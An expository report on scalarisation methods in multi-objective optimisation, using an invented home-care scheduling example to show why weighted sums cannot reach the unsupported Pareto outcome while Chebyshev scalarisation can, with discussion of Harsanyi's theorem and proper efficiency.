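# Scalarisation methods in multi-objective optimisation and the welfare trade-offs they can and cannot reach

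## Objectives, Pareto fronts and a worked example

Multi-objective optimisation is the branch of applied mathematics that studies decisions with several goals, where more of one usually means less of another. An engineer wants a bridge to be strong and cheap, for example, and a regional planner wants factories and clean rivers. The field's central idea, Pareto optimality, comes from economics. Francis Edgeworth stated it in 1881 and Vilfredo Pareto developed it further in 1896, according to *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications* (Miettinen, 1994).

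Practitioners usually solve multi-objective problems by scalarisation, which combines all the objectives into one score so that an ordinary optimiser can search for the plan that scores highest. The scoring formula determines which compromises the optimiser can return. With the most common formula, the weighted sum, the optimiser cannot reach some sensible compromises, whatever the weights.

### Five plans for a home-care service

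Suppose a company sends carers to the homes of elderly clients. Its scheduling software sets who visits whom and when, and can use any of five plans. Each plan has two scores, and higher is better on both.

| Plan | Efficiency | Client welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 |
| B | 90 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 55 |
| D | 40 | 90 |
| E | 50 | 50 |

The plans are invented, but people who build such software know the conflict between the two columns. *A biobjective Home Care Scheduling Problem with dynamic breaks* (2024) sets the cost of a schedule against client satisfaction. The cost comes from overtime and the hours carers spend travelling or idle, while satisfaction depends on clients' preferences about the carer and the time of day. The two scores here stand for much the same things. Plan A packs the rounds tightly and sends whichever carer is nearest. Plan D keeps each client with a familiar carer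 at a regular hour, which requires long drives.

A plan is something the company can do, and its *outcome* is the list of resulting objective values, here a pair of scores. A plan x from the set X of available plans has the outcome f(x) = (f₁(x), …, fₘ(x)), with one entry for each of the m objectives. An outcome is attainable if some plan in X produces it.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

One outcome *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. C dominates E because it scores 60 to E's 50 on efficiency and 55 to E's 50 on welfare. Anyone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to choose E over C.

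An outcome is *Pareto optimal* when no attainable outcome dominates it. A qualifies because it has the highest efficiency on the list, and D because it has the highest welfare. B qualifies because only A is more efficient, and A has 30 points less welfare. C qualifies because only A and B are more efficient, and both have less welfare. The outcomes of A, B, C and D form the *Pareto front*.

An option can be Pareto optimal and still score poorly on welfare, as A does with a score of 10. Whether an option is Pareto optimal also depends on which others are available. If C were removed, E would become Pareto optimal, because A and B score lower than E on welfare, and D scores lower on efficiency.

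Many theorems use a weaker notion. An outcome is *weakly Pareto optimal* when no attainable outcome is better on every objective. A sixth plan at (100, 5) would be weakly Pareto optimal but not Pareto optimal. A would dominate it, with the same efficiency and more welfare, but no plan would beat it on both scores, because none has an efficiency above 100. Some scalarisations guarantee only weak Pareto optimality, so an optimiser using one of them could return the sixth plan and give up five points of welfare with no gain in efficiency. The two notions agree on the five actual plans, and E satisfies neither because C beats it on both scores.

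The *ideal point* combines the best value of each objective taken alone. Here it is (100, 90), the efficiency of A with the welfare of D. No plan attains it, because the objectives conflict. Several methods measure how far each plan falls short of it. For technical reasons, they sometimes use a *utopian point* instead, which is slightly better on each objective, say (101, 91).

### Why some rule has to choose

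The front eliminates one of the five plans but does not rank the remaining four. Miettinen writes that all Pareto optimal solutions are mathematically equally good, and that choosing one requires information the objectives do not contain. Moving from B to D loses 50 points of efficiency and gains 50 points of welfare. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the company owes its clients and what it can afford, which the table does not show.

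A person can look at the four plans and pick one. The home-care model with dynamic breaks aims to produce the Pareto front, or a good approximation to it, and leaves that choice to the company. Software that has to issue tomorrow's rota on its own must choose a single plan, so someone has to give it a rule. Plausible rules give different results. Maximising efficiency alone selects A, and maximising welfare alone selects D. Adding the two scores produces a tie between B and D at 130. Ranking the plans by the lower of their two scores puts C first, with 55.

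All of these rules are scalarisations. Each uses a function s to turn an outcome into a single number, and the optimiser maximises s(f(x)) over the available plans. Most scalarisations also have parameters, such as weights or target levels, that somebody must set. *Mathematical models and heuristics for the home health care routing and scheduling* (2023) reports that most studies of this routing and scheduling problem use scalarisation, and that assigning the weights can confuse the people whose preferences the weights should express.

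### The dent at C

On a plot with efficiency on the horizontal axis and welfare on the vertical, every point on the straight line from B to D has scores that add up to 130. C's scores add up to 115, so C lies below the line. At C's efficiency of 60, welfare is 70 on the line but only 55 at C. C is on a *non-convex part of the front*, a stretch that lies below the straight lines joining other attainable outcomes.

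Because of the dent, the front contains two kinds of Pareto optimal outcome. An outcome is *supported* if it maximises some weighted sum w₁f₁(x) + … + wₘfₘ(x) whose weights are non-negative and not all zero, and *unsupported* if no such weights exist.

There is a way to tell which is which without trying out weights. Neussel and Stein (2025), in *On Supportedness-Promoting Image Space Transformations in Multiobjective Optimization*, use a theorem that comes to this when the objectives are maximised: an outcome is supported exactly when no mixture of other Pareto optimal outcomes beats it on every objective at once. A mixture is a weighted average of outcomes. (The theorem needs every outcome off the front to have a Pareto optimal outcome that dominates it, which always holds for a finite list.)

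C fails the test because an equal mixture of B and D averages (65, 65), which is better than C's (60, 55) on both scores. A and D pass because A has the highest efficiency on the list and D has the highest welfare, and no average can exceed either. B also passes. A mixture of A, C and D with an efficiency above 90 must be more than three quarters A, so its welfare stays below 30, short of B's 40. The front therefore has three supported outcomes, A, B and D, and one unsupported outcome, C, which no choice of weights in a weighted sum can select.

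The mixture is only a geometric device at this stage. It is a separate and more contentious question whether the company could run B in some weeks and D in others, and whether its clients would then be as well off as the average suggests.

Definitions of "supported" conflict, as Bachtler (2026) warns in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*. That paper allows zero weights, as this report does. Könen and Stiglmayr (2025), in *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization*, call an outcome supported only if some strictly positive weights select it, and weakly supported if weights may be zero. The difference does not affect the five plans, because they form a combinatorial problem, in which each plan is a selection from finitely many parts. *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026) notes that the definitions coincide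 for such problems when there are two objectives.

### What the scores take for granted

To produce a welfare score of 55, somebody has to measure how the clients are doing, reduce the findings to one number, and put that number on a scale where differences between scores are meaningful.

The first two steps are feasible, at least roughly. The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) is a family of questionnaires about the parts of a person's quality of life that care services affect. *Use of the adult social care outcomes toolkit (ASCOT) in research studies* describes its origin in the economic evaluation of long-term care, including home care. ASCOT covers eight attributes, among them personal safety, food and drink, control over daily life, and dignity. *An assessment of the construct validity of the ASCOT measure* tested the attributes in interviews with 301 older users of publicly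 funded home care in England. It found good evidence of validity for most of them, but less for food and drink and for dignity.

Other people's preferences then determine how the answers are combined into one number. *Day centres for older people* explains that each answer falls into one of four levels, from high needs to an ideal state, and that researchers weighted the levels using choice experiments with service users and with members of the public. The resulting score ranges from −0.17 to 1, where 1 is ideal and 0 is equivalent to being dead. The welfare score that enters the scheduling problem is therefore already a scalarisation of eight domains, and the compromise among them is not visible in the scheduling problem.

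The welfare measure also pools the clients. If the company averages over them, a welfare of 55 could mean that every client is at 55, or that half are at 90 and half at 20. Social welfare functions, which rank outcomes by the well-being of each person affected, address that problem. Some modellers keep part of welfare out of the score. *Robust Routing and Scheduling of Home Healthcare Workers* (2024), for example, treats continuity of care and punctuality as hard constraints and optimises only cost and preferences.

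The assumption about differences is easy to overlook because dominance uses only the order of the scores. Any rescaling of welfare that preserves this order leaves A, B, C and D Pareto optimal and E dominated by C, but it can change which points are supported. Suppose the company found that the step from 55 to 90 on the questionnaire makes little difference to clients' lives, and rescored D's welfare from 90 to 60 without changing the other scores. The line from B to the new D would pass through a welfare of 52 at C's efficiency of 60. C, with a welfare of 55, would now lie above the line, and the dent would be gone. With a weight of 1 on efficiency and 3 on welfare, C would score 225, ahead of D at 220 and B at 210.

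Compression of this kind is plausible. *What’s important when caring for a loved one?* estimated how 1,001 Austrians valued the answer levels in the version of ASCOT for informal carers, the relatives and friends who provide care. Only the personal safety domain had roughly equal steps between levels. In all the others, the gap between the two best levels was very small, so a score that counted levels would exaggerate differences at the top. The study concerns carers rather than clients, but nothing suggests that clients would value the levels as more evenly spaced.

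Neussel and Stein show more generally which smooth rescalings keep supported outcomes supported when each objective is maximised, rescaled separately and kept in the same order. A rescaling is guaranteed to do so if and only if it is concave, meaning that each further point on the old scale adds no more than the point before. A concave rescaling may also make unsupported outcomes supported, as it did with C. A strictly convex rescaling can create a dent in a Pareto front that had none. Changing only the unit or zero point does neither, because straight lines stay straight. Whether C is unsupported therefore depends on how the company measures welfare as well as on what its carers can do, so the strength of the case against weighted sums depends on how well the scale is justified.

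### What a method can reach, and what it selects

A method *reaches* an outcome if some setting of its parameters makes that outcome optimal, even if it ties with another. With equal weights, B and D tie for the best total, so weighted sums reach both.

A method's reach is the set of plans it can select across all settings, which is different from the plan it selects at the setting somebody has entered. People who complain about an optimiser's choices do not always say which they mean. With a weight of 0.6 on efficiency and 0.4 on welfare, B wins with 70 points, against 64 for A, 60 for D and 58 for C. With the weights swapped, D wins with 70, against 60 for B. A manager who dislikes B can therefore get another plan by changing the weights, but no weights select C, so a manager who wants C would have to change the formula or the scores.

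Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, a paper on a chat interface for steering this kind of optimiser, puts the cost of limited reach into an inequality. Let F be the set of scalarisations that the software offers, each with its parameters filled in, let x*(s) be the plan that the solver returns for the scalarisation s, and let V be the value that the decision-maker attaches to an outcome. Then

max over s in F of V(f(x*(s))) ≤ max over x in X of V(f(x)).

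The left side is the best the decision-maker can get by adjusting the software, and the right side is the best that any plan offers. The two are equal only if the software can produce an outcome that the decision-maker ranks first. If the manager ranks C first and F contains only weighted sums, the left side is smaller, whatever weights she chooses.

Ceyhan points out that the available outcomes also depend on how well the solver can optimise each formula, so a method may reach C in theory while the software that implements it stops at a worse outcome. Even a method that can reach all four plans on the front does not by itself protect the clients, because a careless setting can still select A, which has a welfare score of 10.

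## Weighted sums: what fixed weights can and cannot reach

A weighted sum scores each plan x by w₁f₁(x) + … + wₘfₘ(x), where no weight is negative and at least one is positive. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change how the plans rank, so users normally make the weights add up to 1. The home-care company then only has to choose the welfare weight, w. Efficiency gets 1 − w, and a plan scores (1 − w) × efficiency + w × welfare.

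Williams and Cai (2024), in *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems*, describe the weighted sum as one of the most commonly used scalarisations. The uses they list include ranking computer servers and comparing renewable energy sources for Taiwan.

### The case for adding

The weights amount to an exchange rate. With weight w on welfare, the company treats one point of welfare as worth w/(1 − w) points of efficiency: a third of a point when w is 0.25, a whole point when w is 0.5. A client's family or a regulator can read that rate and argue that it is too low. (The rate depends on the units, of course. If the company recorded efficiency in euros a day, the same two weights would express a different bargain.)

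The sum is also easy to optimise. A sum of linear functions is linear, and a sum of concave functions is concave, so a solver for one objective of either kind can handle the sum of several without modification.

If every weight is strictly positive, any plan with the highest weighted sum is Pareto optimal. Suppose plan x has the highest sum but some plan y dominates it. Then y is at least as good as x on every objective and better on one. Each term in y's sum is therefore at least as large as the matching term in x's, and one is larger, so y has the higher sum, which is a contradiction. This argument needs no assumption about the shape of the attainable set, so it works for five plans in a table as well as for a continuum. A company that sets w strictly between 0 and 1 will never get E.

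### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi gave a more principled reason for adding utilities. He argued that, given certain premises about how to rank risky prospects, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

"Utility" here means von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for rational preferences between lotteries. The preferences must be complete and transitive, they must vary continuously with the odds, and they must not change when both options are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some numerical function, which is that person's utility.

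Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

1. Each individual's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms.
2. The preferences of society, or of whoever decides on its behalf, satisfy them too.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

It follows that social utility has the form W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b, where Uᵢ is the utility of person i and the a's and b are constants. The third premise means that society's ranking can depend only on individual expected utilities. The second means that society values a fifty-fifty lottery halfway between its two prizes, and likewise for other odds. Only a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant, meets both conditions. The third premise leaves open whether the weights are positive. They are positive under a stronger version, in which society prefers one lottery to another whenever somebody does and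 nobody has the opposite preference.

The theorem does not fix the size of the weights. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, an informal exposition, compares the result to an election in which some people's votes count for more. Harsanyi thought that a rational person judging impersonally would imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in the society, and would therefore maximise the unweighted average of utilities. *Weighted utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the market* instead derives the weights from the limits of perception. Each person has a smallest noticeable step in utility, and the weights are the inverses of those steps. On the same account, competitive markets also maximise a weighted sum, with weights that give each dollar a vote instead of each person.

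Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) write in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* that most applied work bases its welfare analysis on Harsanyi's representation, but they argue that this representation may overlook how welfare is distributed. The company's welfare score has the same weakness if it averages over the clients.

Another objection is that numbers representing a person's choices between gambles need not measure how well her life is going. This matters for the home-care table, where the efficiency score is not obviously anyone's utility, and the welfare score is a utility in Harsanyi's sense only if the clients would rank gambles by its expected value.

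### On a convex set, some weights fit every optimum

With strictly positive weights, the optimiser returns only Pareto optimal outcomes. Whether it can return all of them depends on the shape of the attainable set. The set is convex if the straight line between any two attainable outcomes stays inside it. If the set is closed and convex, every Pareto optimal outcome maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights, a result that Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) call well known in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*.

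The proof starts with a Pareto optimal outcome u in a convex set U of attainable outcomes, and the set Q of all points, attainable or not, that are better than u on every objective. Q is also convex, and it has no point in common with U because u is Pareto optimal. By the separating-hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) therefore separates the two sets. This means there are weights w₁, …, wₘ, not all zero, and a constant c such that the weighted sum is at least c everywhere in Q and at most c everywhere in U.

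None of these weights can be negative. Q contains points with arbitrarily high values on any one objective, and a negative weight on that objective would bring the weighted sum at some of them below c. Q also contains points arbitrarily close to u, so the weighted sum at u is at least c. Since u belongs to U, the sum is also at most c. It therefore equals c, the highest weighted sum in U.

A company's attainable set is roughly convex when the company can adjust its plans continuously and each objective has constant or diminishing returns. (Strictly, the set may become convex only after one adds every outcome that an attainable one dominates, but this does not affect the result.) Schedules cannot be adjusted continuously, because a carer either visits a client on Tuesday or does not. Williams and Cai warn that weighted sums may work poorly on non-convex problems. One of their examples is the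 travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a list of places, and a carer's daily round is such a tour.

### Why the dent is missed

For given weights, the points with the same weighted sum form a straight line on the plot of efficiency against welfare. Lines for higher sums run parallel to it, further up and to the right. The plan with the highest sum is the first one such a line touches as it slides towards the origin from beyond all the plans.

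Changing w tilts the line but keeps it straight, so it first touches the attainable outcomes on their outer hull, the edge of the smallest convex set that contains them all. C lies behind the segment from B to D, so at any permitted tilt the line reaches another plan before C. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explained geometrically why the method finds points on all parts of the front only when the front is convex. For minimisation, which they studied, a convex front is one without dents.

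The scores at a few values of w show the same thing in numbers.

| Weight on welfare (w) | A | B | C | D | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82 | 80 | 59 | 50 | 50 | A |
| 0.4 | 64 | 70 | 58 | 60 | 50 | B |
| 0.5 | 55 | 65 | 57.5 | 65 | 50 | B and D |
| 0.6 | 46 | 60 | 57 | 70 | 50 | D |
| 0.8 | 28 | 50 | 56 | 80 | 50 | D |

For a weight w, A scores 100 − 90w, B scores 90 − 50w, C scores 60 − 5w and D scores 40 + 50w. A wins when w is below 0.25, B when it is between 0.25 and 0.5, and D when it is above 0.5. C never wins, because it needs w to be at least 2/3 to match B and at most 4/11 (about 0.36) to match D.

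The equal mixture of B and D leads to the same result because it scores 65 at every w, and C never scores more than 60.

The dent also makes the optimiser jump from B at w = 0.49 to D at w = 0.51, which lowers efficiency by 50 points and raises the clients' welfare by 50. A manager who thinks B is a little hard on the clients and raises w slightly sees no effect until the whole schedule changes. At exactly 0.5, the result depends on how the solver breaks the tie.

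A manager can reasonably prefer C to both B and D, even though no fixed exchange rate between welfare and efficiency fits her choices. By choosing C over B she gives up 30 points of efficiency for 15 of welfare, so a point of welfare must be worth at least two points of efficiency to her. By choosing C over D she gives up 35 points of welfare to keep 20 of efficiency, so a point of welfare must be worth at most 4/7 of a point of efficiency. Both choices make sense if she thinks welfare matters a great deal up to about 55 and much less after that, which is an ordinary view to hold about needs. Fixed weights on the raw scores cannot express this view, but the company could transform the scores before adding them.

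Trying more weights does not solve the problem. Alfaris makes this point about using smaller steps between weights in *Multiobjective Optimization (II)*, a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and recommends an adaptive method by Il Yong Kim and Olivier de Weck instead. The method starts with ordinary weighted sums, finds wide gaps between neighbouring winners, and searches each gap again under extra constraints. For the gap between B and D, the constraints would require a plan to beat B's welfare of 40 and D's efficiency of 40 by some margin. A margin of 5 points leaves only C and E, and C wins whatever the weights. A margin above 15 points leaves no plans. The method can therefore reach C, but mainly because the constraints exclude B and D, and someone has to choose a suitable margin.

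A follower of Harsanyi could reply that C *ought* to lose. Suppose both columns were utilities in his sense, one for the clients and one for the people who fund the service. A coin toss between B and D has an expected value of 65 for each group, which is more than either gets from C, so society should prefer the toss to C. But a society that ranks lotteries by expected utility cannot value a toss more highly than the better of its two outcomes, so it must prefer at least one of B and D to C. The argument applies even if the company cannot toss the coin, because it concerns only what the company would prefer if it could.

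I find no gap in this reasoning, so anyone who wants C must either reject one of Harsanyi's premises or deny that the two scores are utilities of the required kind.

The manager in the example can take the second course. If welfare matters less to her above 55, the raw welfare score is the wrong utility to use in Harsanyi's sum.

### Zero weights and positive weights

Even when the set of achievable outcomes is convex, weighted sums do not match the Pareto front exactly. Every Pareto optimal outcome is optimal for some weighted sum with non-negative weights, but some of those weights may have to be zero.

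Suppose the company could adjust its schedules continuously, and the attainable outcomes filled a square with both scores running from 0 to 100 and the top right corner rounded to a quarter circle of radius 80. This set is convex, and its Pareto front is the arc from (100, 20) to (20, 100).

If the company gives welfare a weight of zero, every outcome with an efficiency of 100 ties for first place, including those with a welfare of 0, 10 or 20. Of these, only (100, 20) is Pareto optimal. The solver may return (100, 0), which loses 20 points of welfare with no gain in efficiency.

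If the company gives welfare any positive weight, the selected outcome moves up the arc. At w = 0.01, its welfare is about 20.8. The outcome (100, 20) is Pareto optimal, but it can be selected only when welfare has zero weight, which also allows outcomes that it dominates. Che and colleagues begin their working paper with a set of this shape.

Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that, on a closed convex set, every Pareto optimal outcome is the limit of outcomes that win with strictly positive weights. As w shrinks towards zero, the winner gets arbitrarily close to (100, 20), so the loss is negligible in practice. By contrast, no sequence of weights brings the winner closer to C, because the winner is always A, B or D.

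With two objectives, the limits are always Pareto optimal as well. With three they need not be, as Che and colleagues show with a "tilted cone" adapted from the 1953 paper. The set contains an arc of the unit circle, the point V = (0, 1, 1) and all their mixtures. The arc starts at K = (0, 1, 0) and runs through points whose first two values are positive and whose third is zero. A point on the arc just beyond K wins under some strictly positive weights if the third weight is small enough. Such points come arbitrarily close to K, so K is a limit, but V dominates K because it has the same first two values and a higher third. Taking limits recovers every Pareto optimal outcome but, in this case, also includes a dominated one.

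### Proper efficiency

In *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, a RAND Corporation memorandum that became a journal article in 1968, Geoffrion (1967) identified what is peculiar about an outcome like (100, 20). As the step up the arc from that point shrinks, the ratio of welfare gained to efficiency lost grows without limit. A gain of 8 points in welfare reduces efficiency by about 0.4 points, a ratio of about 20. A gain of 1 point reduces it by about 0.006, a ratio of 160, and for a gain of 0.1 points the ratio is about 1,600.

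Geoffrion's definition rules this out. A Pareto optimal plan x° is *properly efficient* if there is some finite number M with the following property. Whenever another plan x improves on x° in an objective i, there is at least one objective j that gets worse, and for which

(fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x°)) / (fⱼ(x°) − fⱼ(x)) ≤ M.

An improperly efficient plan can be changed to produce gains in one objective that are arbitrarily large relative to every loss they cause. Geoffrion considers such a plan undesirable unless the decision-maker already has enough of that objective.

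Two theorems connect the definition to weighted sums. First, any plan x° that maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights is properly efficient. Geoffrion proves this by showing that M can be m − 1 times the largest ratio between two of the weights, where m is the number of objectives. If this bound failed for some plan x and objective i, moving from x° to x would produce a gain in i greater than M times the loss in each of the other objectives. Multiplying each of these inequalities by wᵢ/(m − 1) and adding them shows that the weighted gain would exceed the total weighted loss. Then x would have a higher weighted sum than x°, which contradicts the choice of x°.

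At w = 0.4, for example, the weighted sum selects B and the bound is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The best ratio available from B is 1, for a move to D.

The second theorem is the converse and needs stronger assumptions. If the set of plans is convex and every objective is concave, every properly efficient plan maximises the weighted sum for some strictly positive weights. Under those assumptions, the efficient plans that strictly positive weights cannot reach are exactly those with unbounded ratios.

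C is not one of these anomalies. Moving from C to B gains 30 points of efficiency and loses 15 of welfare, a ratio of 2. Moving from C to D gains 35 points of welfare and loses 20 of efficiency, a ratio of 1.75. No other move from C has a ratio above 2, so C is properly efficient with M = 2. Every Pareto optimal plan on a finite list is properly efficient, because a finite list has a largest ratio. Weighted sums miss C only because the five plans do not form a convex set.

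### Maximising in rounds

Some decision-makers might still want (100, 20). A company that puts efficiency first and considers welfare only to break ties would choose it. Che and colleagues maximised several weighted sums in succession to include such outcomes without including dominated ones.

In the first round, the optimiser maximises one weighted sum and keeps all the winners. In each later round, it maximises another weighted sum among the winners that remain. Weights may be zero in the earlier rounds but must all be strictly positive in the last. On a closed convex set, an outcome is Pareto optimal if and only if it remains among the winners after some finite sequence of these rounds, and the sequence never needs more rounds than there are objectives. In the rounded square, first-round weights of 1 on efficiency and 0 on welfare keep the whole right-hand edge. Equal weights in the second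 round then select (100, 20).

The easy half of the proof shows that no outcome dominates a survivor. A dominating outcome would do at least as well in every round, so it would also reach the last one. Every objective has positive weight in that round, so the dominating outcome would score strictly better and the survivor would be eliminated.

The other half uses the geometry of convex sets. Pareto optimal outcomes lie on faces of the set, such as corners, edges and flat sides. A single weighted sum cannot always isolate a face, but a sequence of them can, because each round reduces the dimension of what remains. The known geometrical result allows negative weights, which Che and colleagues removed by adding a large multiple of the previous round's weights to the current ones. This does not change the order of the remaining candidates, because they all tied in the previous round.

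*Supplement to “‘Near’ Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima”* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows that one round with strictly positive weights is enough to reach every Pareto optimal outcome if the attainable set is a polyhedron, meaning that it has only flat sides. The attainable set is a polyhedron when the objectives and constraints are linear and the plans can vary continuously.

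*"Near" weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2024) combines the two rounds above into a single sum by using infinitesimals, which are positive quantities smaller than any ordinary positive number. If ε is infinitesimal, weights of 1 + ε on efficiency and ε on welfare have the same effect as the two rounds.

The article also identifies what this costs in principle. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers had shown that a ranking of utility vectors is a weighted sum with positive weights exactly when it satisfies three axioms, which Che and colleagues restate as follows:

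- *Pareto Principle*: a dominating vector ranks higher.
- *Invariance*: the ranking of two vectors stays the same if one adds the same vector to both or multiplies both by the same positive number.
- *Continuity*: a strict preference survives sufficiently small changes to everyone's utility.

Maximising in rounds satisfies the first two axioms but not the third. The efficiency-first rule ranks (100, 20) above (100, 0), but the order reverses if the first outcome loses even a millionth of a point of efficiency. Small changes in welfare leave the order intact, so the rule still satisfies a weaker axiom, which requires the preference to survive small changes to the utility of at least one individual.

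That difference is substantial for the clients. Che and colleagues note that people who receive a positive weight only in later rounds count for infinitely less than those who receive one earlier. They compare the procedure to serial dictatorship, versions of which universities use to assign campus housing. People choose one after another, each taking the best of what is left, and in the home-care case the clients would choose last.

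The repair does not make C reachable. Che and colleagues assume throughout that the attainable set is convex, which they regard as a mild condition because it holds, for instance, when every lottery over outcomes is available. The five plans alone do not form a convex set. Whatever non-negative weights the company uses in the first round, at least one of A, B and D beats C, and no later round can bring C back.

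The *Supplement* also gives a one-round alternative that uses the lowest of several weighted sums instead of a single one. In the rounded square, scoring each point by the lower of its efficiency and 5/6 of its two scores' total makes (100, 20) the unique winner, with a value of 100. Che and colleagues consider this function further from utilitarianism because they know of no natural axioms that single it out, and they again prove their result only for convex sets. However, its lines of equal score have corners, so it can select points in a dent that the straight lines of a weighted sum would miss.

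## Chebyshev scalarisation: minimising the worst shortfall

A weighted sum lets a high score on one objective make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, plan D ties with B because its welfare of 90 offsets its efficiency of 40. A manager who thinks the company would fail at an efficiency of 40 will not accept D, and a client's family might not accept B because its welfare is only 40.

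Chebyshev scalarisation removes the offset. It scores each plan only by its worst weighted shortfall from the ideal point, and the plan with the smallest worst shortfall wins. (The name refers to the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev. Many papers spell it Tchebycheff.) If z is the ideal point and the λᵢ are non-negative weights that add up to 1, the optimiser minimises

max over i of λᵢ(zᵢ − fᵢ(x)),

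which is the same as maximising the negative of that quantity. The ideal point of the home-care company is (100, 90), so with equal weights the plans score as follows. Lower is better.

| Plan | Efficiency shortfall | Welfare shortfall | Worst weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| B | 10 | 50 | 25 |
| C | 40 | 35 | 20 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| E | 50 | 40 | 25 |

C wins, although no weighted sum can select it.

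The two methods are the ends of a family that Miettinen describes. Each method in the family raises every shortfall to a power p, adds up the weighted results and takes the p-th root. At p = 1 this is the weighted sum, because minimising a weighted total of shortfalls also maximises the weighted total of scores. As p grows, the largest shortfall counts for more, and in the limit it alone counts. With equal weights, B and D tie at p = 1, B wins at p = 2, and C wins at p = 3. Only the limiting case is guaranteed to reach every Pareto optimal outcome whatever the shape of the front.

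### How the winner changes with the weights

Let λ be the weight on the efficiency shortfall and 1 − λ the weight on the welfare shortfall. A then scores 80(1 − λ) and D scores 60λ. C scores 35(1 − λ) while its weighted welfare shortfall is the larger of the two, up to a λ of about 0.47, and 40λ after that. B scores 50(1 − λ) up to a λ of about 0.83 and 10λ after that. Setting neighbouring scores equal gives the values of λ at which the winner changes.

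| λ | Winner |
|---|---|
| below 0.37 | D |
| 0.37 to 0.56 | C |
| 0.56 to 0.89 | B |
| above 0.89 | A |

A manager who slowly raises λ now passes through all four Pareto optimal plans in order, whereas the weighted sum jumps between B and D. *Analysis of the weighted Tchebycheff weight set decomposition* develops a general theory of such ranges of λ for discrete problems. With more objectives, the ranges become many-sided regions.

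### Why a corner can touch a dent

For a given λ, the plans that score c or better are those with an efficiency of at least 100 − c/λ and a welfare of at least 90 − c/(1 − λ). On the plot, they fill a quadrant with its corner at the bottom left. The quadrant's right-angled edge is the line of equal score. As c grows from zero, the corner moves away from the ideal point along a ray, and the winner is the first plan the quadrant reaches.

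With equal weights and c = 20, the corner is at (60, 50). C, at (60, 55), lies on the vertical arm just above it. B has too little welfare to be inside the corner and D has too little efficiency, so the corner reaches into the dent between them. Chiu (2025), in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, notes that a sharp corner can touch any part of a front, whatever the front's shape.

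The weights therefore set the direction of the ray, and with it the ratio between the shortfalls, rather than an exchange rate. If the company could adjust its plans continuously, the winning plan would normally be at the corner, where the weighted shortfalls are equal. A λ of 0.75 would then make the welfare shortfall three times as large as the efficiency shortfall. A company may find this ratio easier to discuss than an exchange rate, because it describes how the losses are split between welfare and efficiency.

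*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) warns, however, that some formulations use the inverse of the weights. Someone who enters a large number to protect welfare in such a program would give it less protection.

### The reach theorem

The guarantee requires measuring shortfalls from a utopian point, which every plan falls short of on every objective. A plan is then weakly Pareto optimal if and only if it minimises the largest weighted shortfall for some strictly positive weights. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, credit this result to Choo and Atkins (1983). Since every Pareto optimal plan is also weakly Pareto optimal, the method can reach the whole Pareto front.

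To prove that a suitable plan has the lowest score for some weights, let x° be a weakly Pareto optimal plan with shortfalls u₁, …, uₘ. Use the weights 1/u₁, …, 1/uₘ, which can be rescaled to add up to 1. Each weighted shortfall of x° is then 1, so its score is 1. If another plan x had a lower score, all its weighted shortfalls would be below 1, so its shortfall on each objective i would be less than uᵢ. Then x would be better than x° on every objective, which is impossible because x° is weakly Pareto optimal.

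Conversely, no plan can beat the winner on every objective. If one did, all its weighted shortfalls would be smaller, including the largest, so it would have won instead.

C falls short of the utopian point (101, 91) by 41 and 36, so the weights are 1/41 and 1/36, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.47. C has the lowest score at 1, followed by E at 1.24, B at 1.42, D at 1.49 and A at 2.25.

The proof uses only comparisons within each objective, so it holds for an attainable set of any shape, including a convex set, a set with a dented front or a list of five plans. It also holds under any rescaling of the welfare score that keeps the order. The rescored questionnaire that removed the dent at C would change which λ selects C, but Chebyshev scalarisation could reach C under either scoring.

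The theorem also covers the awkward end of the rounded square, the outcome (100, 20). Its shortfalls from the utopian point (101, 101) are 1 and 81, so with weights 1 and 1/81 it scores 1. Every other attainable outcome has less efficiency or less welfare and therefore scores more, so one round with strictly positive weights is enough to find (100, 20).

The best argument for the method is that it assumes almost nothing about what the decision-maker wants. According to Miettinen, a procedure that Ralph Steuer and Eng Ung Choo built on the Chebyshev function in 1983 requires only that more of each objective is better and that the objectives are bounded. The manager who prefers C to both B and D meets these requirements, whatever her reasons.

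### Finding the weights

The proof computes the weights for C from C's own shortfalls. The company does not know those shortfalls until it has found C, so in practice someone has to search for suitable weights.

In Steuer and Choo's procedure, a person guides the search. The computer solves the problem for weights spread over the whole range and shows her a few clearly different outcomes. She picks the one she likes best, the computer narrows the range of weights around those that produced it, and the process repeats. Miettinen thinks the person's task is easy to understand, but lists two drawbacks: the computer throws away many of the solutions it calculates, and a person who changes her mind cannot get back the weights discarded in earlier rounds.

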